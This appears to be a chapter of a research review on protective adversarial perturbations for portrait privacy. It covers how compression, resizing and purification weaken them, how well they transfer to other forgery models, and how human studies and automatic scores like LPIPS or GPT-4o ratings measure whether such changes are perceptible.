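*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (Sun, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested published protection methods on 100 faces. It compared edits of protected photographs with edits of the originals, without further processing, after JPEG compression and a reduction to half size, and after purification. A higher PSNR means less of the protection remains. The last column shows results for the most effective of four purification methods.

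| Protection | Untouched | Compressed and resized | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 23.9 dB | 28.3 dB | 29.0 dB |
| DF-RAP | 12.9 dB | 27.4 dB | 26.7 dB |
| FaceShield | 21.8 dB | 22.2 dB | 26.3 dB |
| FaceLock | 16.6 dB | 17.3 dB | 21.7 dB |

DF-RAP is designed to survive the compression on social networks. It withstood compression alone fairly well but lost most of its effect when resizing was added. Ordinary processing barely changed Sun and colleagues' figures for FaceShield and FaceLock, the two methods against diffusion models, although they conclude that existing methods hold up poorly under such processing. Purification had a much larger effect, removing roughly two-thirds of the squared error that these two methods had caused. The comparison has no unprotected photographs that went through the same steps, so some of the remaining error may come from the processing itself.

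The evidence is worse for personalisation, in which a forger retrains a diffusion model, commonly with DreamBooth, on several photographs of one person and can then generate that person in any scene. In *Location Matters* (2026), which proposes its own protective method, the identity score of the generated faces was 0.09 with protection and 0.66 after mild JPEG compression. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that filtering or purification let DreamBooth reconstruct the protected person. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) gives a face-similarity score of 0.172 for PhotoGuard, which rose to 0.408 after JPEG compression, compared with 0.420 for compressed photographs without protection.

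Popular tools for protecting artists' styles from imitation have had similar problems. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that off-the-shelf techniques were enough to bypass them, and confirmed this with a user study. Their evidence concerns style mimicry, and a face might be easier or harder to protect than a style.

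Purification rarely undoes protection completely. In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), protection lowered face similarity from 0.498 to 0.220, and DiffPure brought it back to 0.375, a little over half the way. Defenders can also design protection to withstand such processing. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* trains its generator with a reward for surviving purification, and its score rose only from 0.070 to 0.123 after JPEG compression. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) takes a comparable approach to diffusion-based purification, but assumes full access to the models involved.

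Another response is to make changes that cleaning is less likely to remove. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025) claims that its protection survives compression, blur and purification. FaceDefense reduced identity similarity by 24.0%, and still reduced it by 23.1% to 23.4% after blur or JPEG compression. Huang and Li didn't test purification.

*GuardDoor* (2025) moves part of the protection into the forgery model by retraining its encoder to recognise an invisible trigger in protected photographs, so that the model fails to edit them properly. This held up better than PhotoGuard against purification, but it requires the model's distributor to cooperate and can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

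### One photograph and later models

The owner protects a photograph once, but a forger can try any model released afterwards. Whether the perturbation still works depends on which parts the new model shares with the old ones. Stable Diffusion XL replaced the image encoder, the text encoders and the denoiser of version 1.5, so, as *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* explains, a perturbation designed for 1.5 targets features that the new model doesn't use.

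Identity embeddings are a somewhat more promising target, because unrelated face swappers often rely on ArcFace or a similar model. This probably explains why NullSwap affected five swappers it was not trained on. FaceDefense, which also attacks the denoiser, transferred unevenly. On photographs from another dataset, it reduced identity similarity by 28.5% on FaceAdapter, the model it was designed against, and by 30.4% on REFace, but by only 14.1% on DiffFace and 6.4% on DiffSwap.

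All these tests used forgery models that already existed when the researchers designed the protection. They show that protection transfers to unfamiliar models, but not that it transfers to later ones, which may process faces differently or routinely clean their inputs. The owner can't update copies that other people have saved, and a face-swapping model that needs only one source photograph can use an old, unprotected one. She can reasonably expect protection to spoil some forgeries by people who use current tools without much care, but she has no good reason to count on it against a model released two years from now.

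## Whether people notice: human studies and automatic substitutes

People will use a protective perturbation on their portraits only if they are willing to post the altered photos, so its visibility matters as much as its effect on forgery models. Most papers on attacks and protective methods estimate visibility with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Fewer include human studies, and the questions put to participants vary from study to study.

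### What a study can ask

A researcher can show people the original and the altered image and ask whether they differ. Other studies show the altered image alone and ask whether someone has modified it, or what it depicts. These are the answers one would expect for four changes:

| Change | Different from the original? | Modified, seen alone? | Same label as before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step out of 255 added to every value | No | No | Yes |
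| Grey wall repainted pale green | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Heavy grain over a horse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiger turned into a realistic striped cat | Yes | Probably not | No |

The right question to ask in a user study depends on whether the viewer has the original to compare. The owner of a portrait does, but her friends usually don't, and *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that people who see a shared photograph don't make this comparison. That paper presents PerceptFace, a method that alters a face so that software can't extract the person's identity but people still recognise them. Its user study asked participants about perceived identity and which version they would prefer to use. Asking about preference is sensible for portraits, but people can prefer one altered version to another and still see that both are altered.

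A study can also ask people which of several altered images is closest to the original. Salamati and colleagues did this, arguing that people are better at stating preferences than at giving numerical distances. Their participants' choices agreed well with one another and could differ from a ranking by the $L_1$ norm. This kind of question identifies the least visibly altered image, but even that image's changes may be easy to spot.

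### Comparing two images from memory

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether people notice the changes, using participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an adversarial version of it, in random order. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds between them. Participants then answered whether the two images were the same or different.

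The blank screen between the images makes the task harder because participants have to compare the second image with their memory of the first. Without it, any changed area would appear to flicker or move, which draws the eye. A portrait's owner who flips back and forth between two files would probably notice more than these participants did.

The study tested seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs of images. It also included pairs of identical images, and participants called 4.1% of those different. The table shows the share of adversarial pairs that participants called different.

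| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv, small shifts of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv, one colour mapping for the image | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, the same LPIPS bounds | 14% | 27% | 45% |

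The 7% share is barely above the 4.1% for identical pairs, so the smallest changes were close to imperceptible under these conditions, but changes capped at 8 steps were not. Metzen et al. and Chen et al. allowed 10 steps in their attacks on street scenes. Such changes may well be visible when the image is shown beside the original, although a busy street hides noise better than a plain background.

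Recolouring was the easiest change to notice, but that doesn't make it a bad attack. People who never see the original might accept the new colours, and this test doesn't measure whether they would.

To check LPIPS, the researchers compared each attack's average LPIPS distance over its pairs with how often participants noticed the attack. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS computed with AlexNet. $L_2$ correlated less strongly than even LPIPS computed with a network with random weights.

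A paired test can also let people answer that neither image looks altered. *IAP* (2025) introduces an attack that changes only a small patch of the image and tries to make the patch invisible. In its study, 28 people with a machine-learning background viewed 20 pairs of a clean and an adversarial image. They could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They identified the adversarial image in 4.2% of the pairs made with IAP and 94.5% of those made with MPGD, an older attack.

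The difference is large enough to be convincing, but 4.2% probably understates what people could see. Someone who faintly suspects the left image can still answer "both clean", whereas a forced choice between left and right would draw on that suspicion. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the margin above 50% would show how well people could detect the changes. The obvious patches in half the pairs may also have led participants to expect something conspicuous.

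### Rating one image on its own

Fazlija and colleagues asked the second question in a set of studies with 346 participants. Their framework, SCOOTER, takes each participant through these steps:

1. A colour-vision test with five images. One mistake excludes the participant, because many of the attacks change colours.
2. An explanation of what counts as modified, followed by six pairs of an ordinary and a hand-edited photograph. The participant has to find the edited one in at least five pairs. None of these edits come from an attack, so the examples don't favour any method.
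3. Ratings of 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are unaltered, fifty come from one attack and six are attention checks, such as a badly corrupted photograph or an image with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Two failed checks exclude the participant.

Each participant sees a random selection of images, which may not include the original of an altered one. Of the 128 people invited to the first study, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the practice pairs, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Everyone invited had said they weren't colour-blind. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of those who failed the colour test weren't paying attention, since they never chose "I don't see a digit".

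The participants were looking for modifications. The recruitment page asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the study had a leaderboard, and half the photographs were altered. A person who glances at a street scene or scrolls past a portrait is much less suspicious, so the studies are a stricter test than most attackers face. They would be stricter still if participants could compare each image with the original.

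### Why finding no difference proves nothing

The usual statistical test is for a difference between two averages. A small or noisy study can miss a large difference, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that people can't tell altered images from real ones.

Suppose a team finds that unaltered images score 0.5 points higher on average, with a standard error of 0.4. The difference isn't significant ($p \approx 0.21$), but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16, so the true gap could be zero or more than a full point. An attack would pass such a test more easily if the study were smaller or less careful.

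Fazlija and colleagues therefore reverse the burden of proof. They call an attack imperceptible if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for unaltered images. The starting assumption is that the gap is larger than this, and the data have to rule that out in both directions. With $\hat g$ for the measured gap (unaltered minus altered) and $SE$ for its standard error, the two one-sided tests use

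$$t_L=\frac{\hat g+0.2}{SE},\qquad t_U=\frac{0.2-\hat g}{SE}.$$

A large $t_L$ is evidence that altered images don't score more than 0.2 points above real ones, and a large $t_U$ is evidence that they don't score more than 0.2 points below. In a large sample, both must exceed about 1.645 for the attack to pass at the usual 5% level. In the small study above, $t_L$ is 1.75 but $t_U$ is −0.75, so the attack fails. If a larger study measured a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, $t_L$ would be 10 and $t_U$ would be 3.3. The attack would pass, even though the ordinary test would find a significant difference. People could detect a difference on average, but it would be too small to matter by the chosen standard.

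Each person rates many images and several people may rate the same image, so the ratings aren't independent. The researchers account for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people and between images separately.

The margin of 0.2 reflects how much average ratings fluctuate between samples. For each of their first three studies, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and measured how much the average rating of unaltered images varied. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, or roughly 0.2 on either side of the middle. The margin isn't based on evidence about how large a gap matters to viewers. A gap of 0.2 could mean that people rate one altered image in five a single point lower, or that one in twenty falls from "definitely real" to "definitely modified", which an attacker might care about much more.

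### The results for seven attacks

The first three attacks below change colours, and the next three use diffusion models. GA-DMI-FSA works without access to the victim model; the researchers added it in a seventh study with 50 more participants. The success rate is the share of 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the attack made the victim model mislabel. Participants rated only images from successful attacks.

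| Attack | Success | Average, altered | Average, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of them passed. For AdvPP, the gap is 0.587 − (−0.519), or about 1.1 points, more than five times the margin of 0.2. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because $t_U$ is negative whenever the measured gap exceeds the margin.

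Failing an equivalence test alone doesn't prove that people notice an attack, since the small made-up study failed too. The evidence here is much stronger because the $p$-value of the test against the upper limit rounds to 1.000 for the six main attacks and is 0.9998 for GA-DMI-FSA. With values this close to 1, a test in the opposite direction would find a gap significantly larger than 0.2.

The visible signs of modification differed by attack. Fazlija and colleagues report that Natural Color Fool produced strong colour over the whole picture, while cAdv produced distinct coloured patches. DiffAttack often made textures too smooth or damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA tended to produce a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original, with the main object drawn abstractly. Participants rated only how modified an image looked and didn't name its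 content, so the study didn't measure how many of ACA's images still showed the right object.

Newer attacks weren't always better disguised. SemAdv, from 2018, got higher average ratings than four of the other five main attacks. ACA was rated lower than SemAdv, but the gap between its ratings and those of unaltered photographs was slightly smaller, because participants in the ACA study also rated the unaltered photographs lower. They took about 8.4 seconds per image, compared with about 6 in the colour studies. The more convincing fakes apparently made them doubt real pictures too. Raw ratings are therefore hard to compare across studies, so the gap is a better measure.

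The attacks probably looked worse in this study than they would against other models. The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4 steps to any pixel value, and the photographs were ones it classified correctly with especially high confidence. An attack that stops at the first wrong label has to change the image more to fool such a model. The success rates also suggest that this model was harder to fool. SemAdv succeeded on 14.2% of images here, compared with 88.9% against an ordinary ResNet-50 in the ColorFool tests. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the robust model may require more obtrusive changes, and that the published examples may have been chosen for their looks.

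The results undermine the claim that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but they don't show that every image the attacks produce against an unprotected classifier is easy to spot. None of the seven attacks had a pixel norm bound, and attacks with one might also have failed the same test.

The table shows why an attack's success rate and visibility should be judged together. The two attacks with the smallest gaps rarely succeeded, while Natural Color Fool nearly always succeeded and had the largest gap. AdvPP might look more convincing partly because it succeeded only on the easiest 241 photographs, where small changes were enough. A fairer comparison would use photographs on which every attack succeeded.

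Images that transferred to more classifiers weren't consistently easier or harder to spot. For each of the six main attacks, the researchers correlated an image's average rating with how many of four other classifiers it fooled, and the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.08.

### Distances between sets of images

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so a cheaper substitute would be useful. Papers on generative models often use scores like FID, which compare whole sets of images. Fazlija and colleagues tested several such scores, using features from the image network DINOv2.

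People noticed Natural Color Fool more easily than any other attack, yet it had the best Fréchet distance, 147, while AdvPP had the worst, 1,865. Natural Color Fool also came first when the researchers combined eight automatic measures into one ranking, and AdvPP and ACA came last.

Differences in the number of images probably explain part of this reversal. The comparison used all 2,966 originals but only the successful adversarial versions, about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. A set of 241 images must leave out most of the almost one thousand kinds of object in the originals, so its distance from the full set would be large even if the attack had changed nothing. The Fréchet distance also tends to be too high for small samples. Apart from cAdv, the attacks with fewer images had larger distances.

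The kernel distance, whose standard estimate doesn't have this sampling bias, gave a less extreme result. AdvPP scored 0.049 and Natural Color Fool 0.067 (lower is better), which matches how people ranked the two. But DiffAttack and ACA had the worst kernel distances, although people found both more convincing than Natural Color Fool. These scores are still poor substitutes for human ratings, but they may disagree with people a little less than the combined ranking suggests.

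A more basic limitation is that a score for a set of images can't identify a single implausible image, such as a portrait with green skin.

### Scores for single images

Fazlija and colleagues then computed 15 scores that compare an altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Within each attack, they correlated these scores with the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a neural network that estimates image quality, correlated best with the ratings overall. The table also shows the average number of ratings per image, calculated from the numbers of participants and rated images.

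| Attack | Correlation of TOPIQ with people | Highest correlation of any score | Ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.459 | 0.459 (TOPIQ) | 8.8 |
| cAdv | −0.057 | 0.169 (PieAPP) | 3.4 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0.127 | 0.149 (PSNR) | 1.7 |
| DiffAttack | 0.267 | 0.267 (TOPIQ) | 2.2 |
| AdvPP | 0.097 | 0.097 (TOPIQ) | 10.4 |
| ACA | 0.135 | 0.135 (TOPIQ) | 2.3 |

Only SemAdv exceeds 0.3. LPIPS didn't come first for any attack, and SSIM was the worst of the 15 for SemAdv, at 0.071.

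Some of these correlations would be low even for a perfect score. When an image has only one or two ratings, its average depends heavily on who rated it. Ratings of Natural Color Fool's images also could not vary much, since most participants were confident that the images were modified. Neither problem explains AdvPP's low correlations well. Its images had about ten ratings each, with an average near the middle of the scale, yet no score had a correlation as high as 0.1.

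The correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for LPIPS doesn't contradict this, because they correlated averages for each attack and bound, which mostly cancelled out differences between individual images. They also varied the strength of each attack by a factor of four. Stronger attacks raise both LPIPS and the share of people who notice, which produces a high correlation even if LPIPS doesn't predict which images at a given strength have the most visible changes.

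In a hypothetical attack, images at the weak setting average an LPIPS of 0.2, and people notice the changes in 10% of them. At the strong setting, the figures are 0.6 and 50%. LPIPS ranks the two settings correctly. But within either setting, its correlation with whether people notice the changes could be zero if noticing depends mainly on something LPIPS doesn't capture, such as whether the image contains a smooth sky or a face.

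Other differences between the studies may matter too. One asked people to compare two images, while the other asked them to judge one image without its original. They also tested different attacks, and most of those in the paired study made fairly small changes.

LPIPS is thus reasonable for choosing between a weak and a strong version of an attack, at least if the attack wasn't designed around LPIPS. It isn't a sound basis for assuring the owner of a particular portrait that nobody will notice the protection.

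### GPT-4o as a first screen

A vision-language model can do the same rating task as a human participant. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a version of the participants' instructions and asked it to rate each image separately. Rating all 2,966 altered photographs from a fully successful attack would have cost about $4.90, compared with $293 for the human study.

| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating | GPT-4o correct |
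|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.81 | 0.49 to 1.03 | 95.8% |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | −0.52 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −0.63 | −1.16 | 61.4% |

A rating counts as correct if it is positive for an unaltered image or negative for an altered one. GPT-4o consistently detected images altered by the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but missed more than two-thirds of those altered by AdvPP.

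GPT-4o does better if we compare average ratings instead. It rated unaltered photographs so highly that the gap between them and AdvPP images was still 1.3 points, slightly more than the human gap of 1.1. GPT-4o would be a poor detector of individual AdvPP images, but its average ratings could serve as a first check on an attack as a whole.

A failure in such a check is more informative than a pass. If the model rates an attack's images far below unaltered ones, the developers have good reason to improve the attack before paying for a human study. If it finds no gap, they still need the human study, because people may see changes that the model misses. These results are for one older model, and a newer one could err in either direction. If it learned to detect traces too faint for people to see, for example, it would overestimate what they notice.

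### When the attack optimises its own grade

Many papers measure visibility with the same score that the attack minimised, which is circular. An attack that minimises LPIPS searches for changes that LPIPS scores as small, including any it scores that way by mistake. A low final value shows that the search worked, but it is much weaker evidence of low visibility than the same value would be for an attack that ignored LPIPS.

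In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed LPA far more often than PPGD at the same LPIPS bound of 0.5. PPGD needed a bound of 1 to become about as visible. LPA may have used more of the permitted distance, or it may have found changes whose visibility LPIPS underestimates. Either way, a reader who knew only the bound would have wrongly thought the two attacks equally visible.

Protective methods such as NullSwap, which used LPIPS in training, have the same problem. The NullSwap paper does test the method's effect on identity with a face-recognition network that was not used in training. An equivalent check for visibility would use human judges or a score that was not used in training.

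Evaluating an attack with a score it didn't optimise reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because different scores miss some of the same changes. LPIPS computed with VGG is not very independent of LPIPS computed with AlexNet. PSNR provides no independent check on an attack that minimised $L_2$, because it is calculated from the $L_2$ distance.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* plots each method's protection against its LPIPS, and includes a version of one method, PDM, with a weaker perturbation to match the visibility of the others. This is better than comparing methods at unrelated strengths, but methods with equal LPIPS can still differ in how often people notice their changes, by a factor of three for LPA and PPGD.

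### What a study should report

The time required is a weak reason for not testing attacks with people. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that generating images for their whole collection with ACA takes about 124 hours on a graphics processor, while each participant in one study spends about 18 minutes.

Their design would also suit the label maps from segmentation attacks. Participants who know such maps could rate a mix of maps from clean and attacked frames, first without the camera image and then beside it. The first rating would measure output stealth, and the second would show whether participants notice the missing pedestrian when they can compare the map with the image. For protected portraits, the most relevant participants are the people photographed. They could compare the two versions for as long as they like and say whether they would post the altered one. Strangers' ratings would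 then show how the portraits look to other people.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend reporting the ratings, the equivalence test and details of the participants. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following minimum for any claim that people don't notice an attack:

- The exact question, whether participants could see the original, and for how long.
- The same participants' answers for unaltered images or identical pairs.
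- The victim model, the attack's success rate at the settings used in the study, and how the researchers chose the images.
- The number of participants, the number excluded and the reasons, along with their ages, pay and time spent.
- The averages and their spread for altered and unaltered images, with a margin fixed in advance and both $p$-values from the equivalence test.
- The labels that people give the altered images.
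- Every visibility score that the attack optimised, and at least one that it didn't.
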